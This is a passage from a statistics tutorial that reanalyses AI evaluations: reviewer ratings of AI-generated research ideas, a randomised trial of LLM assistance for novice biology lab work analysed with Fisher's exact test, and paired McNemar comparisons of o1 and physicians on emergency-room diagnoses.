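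In the 2024 study, grouping reviews by idea inflated the variance only modestly. The standard error for novelty was 0.235 by review and 0.268 by idea, and squaring their ratio gives a rough estimate of the design effect, 1.3. The inflation was modest because ideas had only 2.3 reviews on average and the reviewers agreed little. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and had each half sort ideas into the top and bottom quarter, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, the figure was 72%. Low agreement brings reviews closer to being independent observations, but it also makes it less clear what the scores measure.

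### Ideas and reviewers at once

The design effect accounts for several ratings of one item, but not for raters who each score many items, as they do in most evaluations. Items and raters are then crossed, and the result could have been different with other items or other raters.

In the ten-question example, subtraction cancels a rater's general strictness but not a liking for the system's style, which raises all ten differences by the same amount. Their spread stays the same, so the paired t-test can't register this source of uncertainty. When k raters grade both sides on all n items, the variance of the mean difference has three parts:

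item variance/n + rater variance/k + leftover variance/(n × k)

The item variance is how much the difference between the two sides varies from item to item, and the rater variance is how much raters vary in their preference for one side. Suppose the item variance is 1.73, as before, raters' preferences have a standard deviation of half a point, and there is no other source of variance. With ten items and three raters, the variance of the mean difference is 1.73/10 + 0.25/3 = 0.173 + 0.083 = 0.256. The standard error rises from 0.42 to 0.51, and t falls from 2.88 to 2.37. Adding items would reduce only the item term, 0.173.

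Psychologists have argued about this since 1973, when Clark criticised studies of language and memory for treating their words as the only words of interest, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) say the critique profoundly influenced later practice, though they think many researchers misunderstood it.

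One common response was to run one test by participant and another by item, much as Si and colleagues did with reviewers and ideas. Each test leaves out the variation that the other includes. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the false-positive rate of such tests could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Even when both tests are significant, the combined result may not be. Clark proposed a conservative way to combine them, which divides the product of the two squared t-values by the sum of those squares. If both tests give t = 2.5, the result is 6.25 × 6.25/12.5 = 3.1, which corresponds to a t of only 1.77.

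Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend a mixed-effects model instead, and show that analyses which ignore either participants or stimuli can be badly biased. For the research ideas, such a model has this form:

score = average + source effect + idea effect + reviewer effect + leftover

The source, human or AI, is a fixed effect because the researchers want to estimate the difference between the two. The effects of ideas and reviewers are random, meaning the model treats them as draws from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. The paired t-test is a special case of this model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that with two systems, shared questions and one random effect per question, the model's test statistic is the square of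 the paired t.

Si and colleagues fitted a model of this kind in an appendix, with an additional effect for topic. The AI ideas scored an estimated 0.756 points higher on novelty, with a standard error of 0.331 and p = 0.023. The analysis by idea had given nearly the same estimate, but with a smaller standard error of 0.268. The estimated variance between reviewers was 0.80, about twice the variance between ideas.

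The paper presents this as confirming its main result, but p = 0.023 is uncorrected. Multiplying it by five, as in the analysis by idea, gives about 0.12. For the reranked ideas, p = 0.003 becomes 0.015. A researcher who named novelty in advance as the only question would not need to correct for the other scores. Otherwise, the evidence is good for the AI ideas that a person selected and weaker for those the agent selected.

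The model may also understate the uncertainty. It includes a term for how strict each reviewer is, but not for how much each one favours AI ideas. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) argue that a valid model needs the second term whenever the same people score both conditions. With fewer than four reviews per reviewer, though, the data would give only a poor estimate of each person's preference.

A mixed-effects model accounts only for the sources of variation that researchers include in it. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and at first included a random effect for school subject but none for the individual question. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, about what an unpaired test would give. Adding a random effect for the question reduced it to 0.0130.

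*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much the raters can matter. Eight language models summarized 290 sentences in emojis, and three Bangla speakers each rated every summary. Paired tests with the sentence as the unit found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but tests with the rater as the unit found none. A test on three raters has almost no power, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the models are equal. But the raters' preferences conflicted, and removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases.

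Other evaluations have run into the same problem. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of automated feedback on research ideas, collected several ideas from each participant and used a mixed-effects model because a plain t-test assumes independent data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports higher p-values when the analysis tracks each rater's behaviour across items than when it does not.

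### When researchers carried out the ideas

All of these analyses concern how reviewers rated proposals. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas led to better research by recruiting researchers to carry them out. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning its source. Forty-three finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

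The result now depended on the unit of analysis. When each review counted as one observation, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, each with a corrected p-value of 0.01. When each idea counted as one observation, none of the differences was significant, and the p-value for both excitement and overall quality was 0.175. The analysis by review used one-sided tests and the analysis by idea used two-sided ones, but the results would disagree even with the same kind of test. Two-sided tests by review would give p-values of about 0.03, and one-sided tests by idea would give about 0.09.

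The inflation was probably larger than before, because each project had an average of 4.2 reviews instead of 2.3. A correlation of about 0.23, as implied by the 2024 novelty scores, would give a design effect of 1.7. Si and colleagues conclude that they lacked the power to confirm their hypothesis that models' and researchers' ideas would differ after execution.

They did find a clear difference in how far the scores fell. For each idea, they subtracted the score before execution from the score after it, and then compared the 19 human changes with the 24 AI changes. The differences between the two groups, with the idea as the unit, were:

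| Score | AI lead before | AI lead after | Change in lead | p for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.87 | −0.17 | −1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 1.25 | −0.59 | −1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 1.17 | −0.66 | −1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 0.79 | −0.56 | −1.35 | 0.004 |

Pairing does not seem to explain these low p-values, although Si and colleagues say it does, by removing variation in the quality of the ideas. Pairing helps only when the paired scores are positively correlated, and in their data the correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution were mostly close to zero or negative. For the AI ideas' excitement scores the correlation was −0.32, so subtracting one score from the other added variance. The result is significant because the change is large. It combines the AI's lead before execution with its deficit afterwards.

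Part of the change may also be regression to the mean. Before execution, the AI's lead in expected effectiveness was 1.17 points among the 43 ideas, compared with 0.38 in the full 2024 study, or 0.47 for the reranked ideas. The executed AI ideas had scored unusually well against the human ones. When two rounds of scores are nearly unrelated, an unusual lead tends to shrink in the second round, even if execution has no effect. This could account for 0.7 to 0.8 points of the change in effectiveness, which leaves about a point for other causes.

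The written reviews suggest what those causes were. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while nearly all reviewers of the finished projects looked at the results, and many noticed missing baselines or high computing costs. Some AI proposals had also benefited from promising expensive work. One reviewer was excited by a planned study with native speakers, but the person carrying out the project replaced it with automatic scoring by a language model. This kind of substitution happened in six AI projects and no human ones, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

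Before execution, the 24 AI ideas scored significantly higher than the researchers' ideas on all four measures, even when each idea counted as one observation. These scores reflected reviewers' opinions of the proposals, which turned out to predict very little about the finished projects. A larger sample of proposals or reviewers would have made the estimates of those opinions more precise, but would not have made the opinions better predictors.

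## Fisher's exact test in a trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Two independent groups of researchers carried out the ideas in the previous section, and reviewers rated their work. Fisher's exact test suits experiments with independent groups and a simpler outcome, in which each participant either succeeds or fails.

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a large experiment to test whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The models were already beating experts on written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to two groups. The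 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which newer models have since overtaken.

Everyone worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success. The primary outcome, chosen before the trial began, was completing all three core workflow tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

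The unit of analysis is the participant, because the researchers randomised participants. Each of the 153 participants had five tasks, but that doesn't give 765 independent observations. The two groups also worked in separate rooms, so anything that affected a whole room would look like an effect of AI, and no test on these data could distinguish the two.

### Nine people who finished

Fisher's test starts from a two-by-two table:

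| | Completed the workflow | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 4 | 73 | 77 |
| Internet group | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 9 | 144 | 153 |

Suppose access to AI made no difference to whether anyone finished. The same nine people would then have finished whichever group they were in, and the number of them in the AI group would depend only on the random assignment. The test therefore treats the table's row and column totals as fixed. With those totals fixed, the number of finishers in the AI group, k, determines the rest of the table.

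There are C(153, 9) ways to choose nine people from 153, about 99.6 trillion. To get k finishers in the AI group, the choice must include k of its 77 members and 9 − k of the other 76. The probability is therefore

P(k) = C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) / C(153, 9)

This is the hypergeometric formula. For k = 4, the two numbers on top are 1,353,275 and 18,474,840. Their product is about 25.0 trillion, so the probability is 0.251. The full set is:

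| Finishers in the AI group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.254 | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps, so a result at least as extreme as theirs is one with four or more finishers in the AI group. The probabilities of 4 to 9 finishers add up to 0.759, the published p-value. It is above one half because the AI group had four finishers, slightly fewer than the 4.5 expected by chance.

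The researchers had originally planned a z-test, which approximates these probabilities with a normal curve. The approximation is poor when so few people succeed, so they switched to Fisher's test before they learned who was in which group. They also lowered the threshold for success on one task at that stage. These changes would be suspicious if the researchers had made them after seeing the results, but nobody could yet have known which group they would favour.

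### One-sided and two-sided tests

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test mattered more for a secondary outcome, the cell culture task. In the AI group, 53 of 77 people (68.8%) succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 (55.3%) in the internet group. The one-sided p-value was 0.059.

A two-sided test also counts results that favour the internet group just as strongly. The usual version adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one, which gives 0.097 for cell culture. Some researchers double the one-sided value instead, which gives about 0.12. The two versions differ because the hypergeometric probabilities are not quite symmetrical when the groups differ in size.

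The argument for a one-sided test here is that the trial was about risk, and if the models made novices worse at laboratory work, the policy conclusion would be much the same as if they made no difference. Hong and colleagues also stated the direction in their preregistration, the public plan they filed before the trial. However, a one-sided test at 0.05 is as lenient in the predicted direction as a two-sided test at 0.10, so medical researchers who use one-sided tests often lower the cut-off to 0.025. A one-sided test also can't detect a harmful effect on novices' performance, although the primary outcome shows no sign of one: if the models had no effect, the probability of four or fewer finishers in the AI group would be 0.49.

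The cell culture result is not significant at the 0.05 level with either test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without, which is significant with a one-sided test (p = 0.025) but not a two-sided one (p = 0.0504). But attendance was determined after the random assignment, and people may stay or leave for different reasons in the two groups, so this comparison loses some of the protection that randomisation gives. The researchers also tested four separate tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise the p-value of 0.059 to 0.24.

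Timing provides better evidence that AI helped with cell culture. Participants in the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, with a 95% interval from one to eleven days. Hong and colleagues had planned this analysis but classed it as exploratory.

### What the AI group would have needed

The AI group would have needed 13 finishers out of 77, or 16.9%, for a significant result on the primary outcome, assuming the internet group stayed at five of 76. That is about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. The one-sided p-value is 0.041 with 13 finishers in the AI group and 0.064 with 12.

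The researchers had expected an effect of that size. They planned the trial to have 90% power if the success rates were 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 outside forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, which would have meant about nine finishers against 21 and a p-value of about 0.01. The superforecasters among them, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 8% and 16%. If they had been exactly right, the trial would have had about six finishers against 12 and a p-value of about 0.11, so a real doubling of the success rate could easily have produced a non-significant result.

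Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means that the AI group has twice as many successes per failure as the internet group. The two ratios correspond to AI success rates of about 12% and 17%. These power estimates seem too high for Fisher's test, which the trial used. Adding up the probabilities of all the tables that are significant under that test gives a power of about 24% for the smaller effect and 60% for the larger.

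The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, and the trial ruled out only larger effects. The median forecast implied a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval.

The result is more informative in absolute terms. The difference between the success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which is well below the median forecast of a 15-point gain. If the researchers had fixed a margin of 10 points in advance, they could have concluded that any benefit was smaller than that. They couldn't have ruled out a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 points, which is inside the interval.

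This explains how Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, can express some confidence that there was no large effect while noting that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the estimated effect, putting that group ahead six to five, but the p-value would still have been about 0.5, far from significant.

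Even a precise estimate of zero would apply only to these participants using these models for eight weeks. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors writes that such a trial measures a model's ability together with people's skill at using it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped the models spot what was going wrong. The author values the trial partly because it shows roughly how often novices succeed without AI. If a later trial of the same size found a 15-point gain, 16 or 17 people in the AI group would have finished, more than the 13 needed for significance.

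### Why Fisher's test is conservative

With nine finishers in total, the AI group needs eight of them for a significant result. The p-value is 0.018 for eight and 0.086 for seven, and no value in between is possible. A 5% cut-off is therefore equivalent to a 1.8% cut-off here.

A smaller example shows where the caution comes from. Suppose a trial has three people in each group, and everyone with AI succeeds while nobody without it does. Fisher's test gives 1/C(6, 3) = 1/20 = 0.05, the same as for a perfect score in the tea-tasting experiment with three cups of each kind. The woman in that experiment had to pick out exactly three cups, so the design fixed both sets of totals. The trial fixes only the group sizes, and the number of people who succeeded could have been anything from zero to six.

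If AI makes no difference and each person succeeds with probability π, this result has probability π³(1 − π)³, which is highest at π = 1/2, where it equals 1/64. No other result of this trial could reach 0.05 with Fisher's test, so the actual false-positive rate is at most 1.6%, although the cut-off allows 5%.

Barnard's test and Boschloo's test make use of this gap. Both fix only the group sizes, calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible value of π, and take the highest as the p-value. Barnard's test usually ranks how extreme results are by the size of the difference relative to its standard error, while Boschloo's ranks them by their Fisher p-value. Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, and both tests keep the false-positive rate within the cut-off. In the three-person example, both give a p-value of 0.016. Their main drawback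 used to be the amount of computation they required, but this is no longer a problem for a trial of 153 people.

The mid-p version is simpler and counts only half the probability of the observed table, plus the full probability of all more extreme ones. For cell culture, this lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.059 to 0.044. On the primary outcome, the AI group would have needed 12 finishers instead of 13 for a significant result. Like the mid-p version of the McNemar test, it does not guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the cut-off.

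These are the results for both outcomes, with a Bayesian calculation in the last row that the next part of the section explains:

| One-sided unless stated | Whole workflow (4/77 against 5/76) | Cell culture (53/77 against 42/76) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.76 | 0.059 |
| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | 0.75 | 0.097 |
| Mid-p version | 0.63 | 0.044 |
| z-test, as first planned | 0.64 | 0.042 |
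| Bayesian probability that the AI group's true rate is lower | 0.63 | 0.04 |

All the methods lead to the same conclusion for the workflow. For cell culture, the original z-test would have been significant, and its approximation is reasonable with 95 successes among 153 people. The researchers needed to switch to Fisher's test for the primary outcome, but using it for every task made the cell culture result non-significant. Still, a p-value of 0.042 is not much stronger evidence than 0.059, and treating them as opposite findings gives the cut-off too much weight.

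Statisticians have argued for decades about whether Fisher's test is too conservative. Its defenders say it is reasonable to hold the total number of successes fixed, because that total gives almost no information about which group did better. They can also appeal to random assignment. If AI changes nothing for anyone, the same nine people finish however the groups are assigned, and the hypergeometric probabilities describe exactly what the assignment could have produced. The test is still conservative because only a small number of p-values are possible. That may be acceptable to a researcher whose main worry is a false positive, but in a safety trial a missed effect can be the more serious mistake, which is a good reason to choose Boschloo's test in advance.

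### Simulated evaluations with known success rates

Conservative tests also produce wide confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured their width in simulated evaluations of language models. The CLT, or central limit theorem, states that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. The standard interval for a difference between two success rates relies on this theorem and is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the three-person trial, both standard errors are zero, so this interval would have no width and would imply complete certainty that AI raises the success rate from 0% to 100%.

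For the comparison of independent groups, Bowyer and colleagues drew a true success rate for each of two models uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulated each model's right and wrong answers separately. For each of 100 pairs of rates, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions per model). They repeated the experiment five times. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true difference or odds ratio.

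When there were few questions, intervals based on the normal curve contained the true difference far less often than they should have. Using a t curve instead improved this, but made the intervals so wide in the smallest samples that they were nearly useless.

Researchers can build a confidence interval for the odds ratio by collecting all the values that Fisher's test would not reject. These intervals contained the true value more often than intended, as theory guarantees, but they were often too wide to be useful. With three questions per model, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide, compared with 17% with ten questions, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100.

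The interval has no upper limit whenever the first model gets everything right or the second gets everything wrong, because the observed odds ratio is then infinite or undefined. If every success rate is equally likely, every score from 0 to N is also equally likely, so each of these two events has probability 1/(N + 1). The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (N/(N + 1))², which is 43.75% for three questions and 17.4% for ten.

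Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the data, and updates it to a posterior. With a uniform prior, the update adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group's count. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as intended at every sample size, for both the difference in success rates and the odds ratio.

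That success was nearly guaranteed, however, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. In that case, a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average by construction. The simulations in which the prior was wrong are a fairer test, and in those the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better, especially with few questions. Fisher's test has a different kind of guarantee, which holds for every pair of success rates and not just on average over many.

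The Bayesian approach also gives another explanation of why Fisher's test is so cautious. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 proof that the one-sided p-value is itself a Bayesian probability, but with a strange prior. For the Active Site trial, it is the probability that the AI group's true success rate is lower than the internet group's. The prior is tilted against the conclusion that AI helps, because it adds one imaginary failure to the AI group and one imaginary success to the internet group.

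In the three-person trial this calculation gives exactly 0.05, the same as Fisher's test. With a uniform prior the probability is 1/70, or 0.014. For cell culture, the same prior gives a probability of about 96% that the AI group's true rate is higher. Unlike a p-value, this is the probability that one group is better, but it depends on accepting the prior.

### Partial progress

Fisher's test on completed tasks treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into steps, 22 in all, and recorded how far each participant got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached that step.

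The 22 steps are far from independent, so a sign test on them, which would give a p-value of about 0.00001, would overstate the evidence. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A few more capable participants in one group could put it ahead at nearly every step.

Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by using one number per participant and task, the furthest step reached. They analysed it with ordinal regression, which doesn't treat the steps as equally spaced. For each task, the model estimates a single odds ratio for getting further with AI than without. The probability that this ratio is above 1, meaning that AI helped, ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is moderate evidence of a benefit on each task, and it comes from participants who count as failures in the test on completed tasks.

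A second analysis pooled successes and failures on all five tasks in one Bayesian model. It allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that the effects of AI on the tasks were related, so that results on the other tasks could inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For completing the whole workflow, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a hypothetical similar task, the ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

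The observed ratio for the workflow was 0.79, a small apparent disadvantage for the AI group. The model's estimate showed an apparent advantage instead, because the AI group had done better on four of the five tasks and those results counted for more in the model than the split of nine finishers. Active Site's summary reports the model's range, 0.69 to 2.4, right after the raw completion rates, so readers could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in those rates, which is much larger.

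Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled analysis was post hoc. They turned to it because so few people had completed the tasks. The obvious objection is that researchers who look for a more sensitive method after a disappointing result have many to choose from. They fitted four models and kept the one that best predicted held-out observations, which is a better criterion than choosing the largest effect. All four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

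The choice still leaves the central assumption largely untested. Allowing for individual skill improved the predictions a great deal, but linking the effects across tasks barely changed them (scores of −309.0 with the link and −310.8 without). The data therefore provide little evidence on whether a benefit on one task makes a benefit on another more likely, and five tasks are a small sample from which to predict a sixth. The pooled interval also includes 1, so the analysis suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

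The analysis of steps depends on how accurately the researchers coded them. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked one intermediate step against the laboratory notebooks. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as passing it, but only 33 passed under the stricter criterion used in the recheck. Many of the others had selected the right answer along with several wrong ones, and then used a wrong one. The internet group's count may also have been too high, so correcting both counts could move the comparison in either direction. The final outcome is more reliable because staff tested the finished products, and 12 people in the AI group completed the task under either coding.

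## Emergency-room diagnoses of the same patients, and why Fisher's test ignores the pairing

Each novice in the laboratory trial worked either with AI or without it. In a diagnostic study, the AI system and the doctors can work on the same patients, and Fisher's test then ignores the pairing of their results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, using records from a Boston emergency room. OpenAI's o1, a December 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, and two senior hospital doctors suggested diagnoses for the same 76 patients. Using only what a nurse had recorded on arrival, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, and the two doctors did so for 55.3% and 50.0%.

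*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 79 patients, describes the procedure. The researchers drew patients at random from those admitted through the hospital's emergency room during a two-week period. They extracted the records from three stages: the nurse's first assessment (triage), the emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1, the two doctors and a second model, GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits, scored each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A 4 or 5 counted as a success.

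The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients out of 76:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Brodeur and colleagues report significant differences at the first two stages, based on a mixed-effects logistic regression. This method models right-or-wrong outcomes, usually with a random effect for each patient. It is closely related to McNemar's test, which also compares the AI and human diagnoses within each patient.

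Readers can't repeat the calculation from the percentages alone, because it depends on how often o1 and a doctor were both right about the same patient. They can work out the equivalent numbers for another paired comparison in the same article.

### Seventeen disagreements

The other comparison was between two models, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the older GPT-4. Both attempted the same 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and GPT-4's results came from an earlier study. o1-preview was right or very close on 62 cases (88.6%) and GPT-4 on 51 (72.9%). McNemar's test gave p = 0.015.

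Let b be the number of cases that only o1-preview got right and c the number that only GPT-4 got right. Cases that both got right count towards both totals, so b − c = 62 − 51 = 11. The p-value then determines b and c. Brodeur and colleagues used the statistics program R, whose standard McNemar function calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and compares the result with a chi-squared curve with one degree of freedom. Subtracting 1 is a "continuity correction", which allows for the use of a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. With b = 14 and c = 3, the formula gives 100/17 = 5.88 and p = 0.015. The nearest alternatives don't fit: 13 and 2 would give 0.010, and 15 and 4 would give 0.022. The reconstructed table is:

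| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview right | 48 | 14 |
| o1-preview wrong | 3 | 5 |

These counts are a reconstruction, but they are consistent with the published comparison of the full 0-to-5 scores, in which o1-preview did better on 17 cases and GPT-4 on five. If the counts are right, five of those 22 differences are between scores on the same side of the cut-off, such as a 4 and a 5.

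The exact McNemar test uses only the 17 discordant pairs, the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, which split 14 to 3. The other 53 cases, which both models got right or both got wrong, don't help to decide which is better. Each model's chance of being right is the chance that both are right plus the chance that it alone is right. The first part is the same for both models, so if they are equally good, the second part must be too. A discordant pair is then equally likely to favour either model.

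With 17 discordant pairs, the probability that exactly k of them favour GPT-4 is

P(k) = C(17, k) / 2¹⁷

There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 equally likely patterns. GPT-4 wins no cases in 1 pattern, one case in 17 patterns, two cases in 136 patterns and three cases in 680 patterns. These counts add up to 834, so the probability of three or fewer wins is 834/131,072 = 0.0064. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.013.

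The mid-p version again counts only half the probability of the observed result. In a two-sided test, this means subtracting P(3) = 680/131,072 = 0.0052 once from the doubled value, which gives p = 0.008.

### Six tests on one table

The same 70 cases give these two-sided p-values:

| Test | Uses the pairing? | p |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on scores of 0 and 1 | Yes | 0.007 |
| McNemar, mid-p | Yes | 0.008 |
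| McNemar, chi-squared without correction | Yes | 0.008 |
| McNemar, exact | Yes | 0.013 |
| McNemar, chi-squared with correction (as published) | Yes | 0.015 |
| Fisher's exact test | No | 0.031 |

For the t-test, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Of the 70 differences, 14 are +1, three are −1 and 53 are 0. Their mean is 0.157 and their standard deviation 0.470, so t = 0.157/(0.470/√70) = 2.79 with 69 degrees of freedom. The sign test and the permutation test aren't listed because both give the same result as the exact McNemar test on right-or-wrong data, where every nonzero difference has the same size.

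All six results are significant, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion here. But Fisher's p-value is more than twice that of the exact McNemar test, and the reason is easiest to see in the large-sample versions of the two tests. Without the continuity correction, McNemar's statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For two independent groups of N cases each, the usual statistic can be written as

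z = (b − c) / √(2N × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average share of right answers. The numerators are identical. The unpaired test replaces the observed number of disagreements, b + c, with roughly the number to expect if one side's success on a case had nothing to do with the other's. In this example, p̄ is 113/140 = 0.807, so the unpaired test assumes about 22 disagreements. The models actually disagreed on 17 cases. A lead of 11 is more convincing among 17 disagreements than among 22. Fisher's test uses exact probabilities instead of the normal curve, but it also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

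### What 51 against 42 can mean

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and physician 1 about 42, so b − c = 9. At one extreme, o1 was right about all 42 of the physician's patients and nine more. At the other, they overlapped as little as possible. With 76 patients, they must both have been right about at least 51 + 42 − 76 = 17, which leaves 34 for o1 alone and 25 for the physician alone. These splits, and some in between, give very different results:

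| Only physician 1 right | Only o1 right | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.064 |
| 14 | 23 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 34 | 0.30 |

The difference is significant only if physician 1 was right and o1 wrong about four patients or fewer. That would require a correlation of about 0.55 between the two sets of answers, higher than any that Yeh measured between language programs. o1's lead over physician 1 could therefore easily fall short of significance with the exact test.

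o1's lead over physician 2 is 13 patients, which is significant if physician 2 was right and o1 wrong about 12 patients or fewer. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect 12 or 13 such patients, so even a modest positive correlation would make the lead significant. At admission, o1 was two patients ahead of physician 1, and the exact p-value can't be lower than 0.5, however much their correct answers overlap.

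The split also matters to a hospital. If there were no patients whom only physician 1 diagnosed correctly, o1 was right about every patient the physician was right about. If there were 25, at least one of the two was right about each of the 76 patients, and replacing the physician with o1 would have lost 25 correct diagnoses. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made a related criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), objecting that the article has no analysis of where, or for which patients, the model fails. Reporting how many patients only the physician diagnosed correctly would be a useful start.

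### When Fisher's test is a reasonable fallback

When a paper gives only the totals, readers can use Fisher's test, and Bowyer and colleagues also suggest unpaired methods in that case. If the AI system and the humans tend to do worse on the same items, a significant Fisher result is good evidence of a difference, but a non-significant one may only reflect the missing pairing information.

For the triage results, Fisher's test gives p = 0.18 against physician 1 and p = 0.048 against physician 2. o1 and the physicians read the same records, and some patients' illnesses are more obvious than others, so their successes are probably positively correlated. If so, the paired p-value against physician 2 is probably below 0.048. If o1 and the physician had tended to succeed on different patients, Fisher's test would overstate the evidence. Anyone who uses it as a fallback should also report the lowest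 and highest possible McNemar p-values, as in the table above. If both are on the same side of 0.05, significance at that level doesn't depend on how the successes overlap.

Ignoring the pairing makes true differences harder to detect, even when it is safe. Arawjo simulated right-or-wrong answers to the same items and compared two Bayesian intervals, one for paired data and one for independent groups. The unpaired interval was 17% wider on average and detected 15% of the true differences, while the paired one detected 24%.

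The article by Brodeur and colleagues also compares two groups made up of different cases, which can't be paired, so Fisher's test would be a natural first choice. The training data for o1-preview ended in October 2023, so the model might have memorised older journal cases. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before that date and 73.5% of later ones (p = 0.59). These percentages fit 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.48. The published value matches a chi-squared test with a continuity correction. With only 34 newer cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 23 percentage points, so the comparison can't rule out a sizeable advantage from memorisation. All 70 cases in the comparison with GPT-4 date from before the cut-off.

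### Simulations of paired right-or-wrong answers

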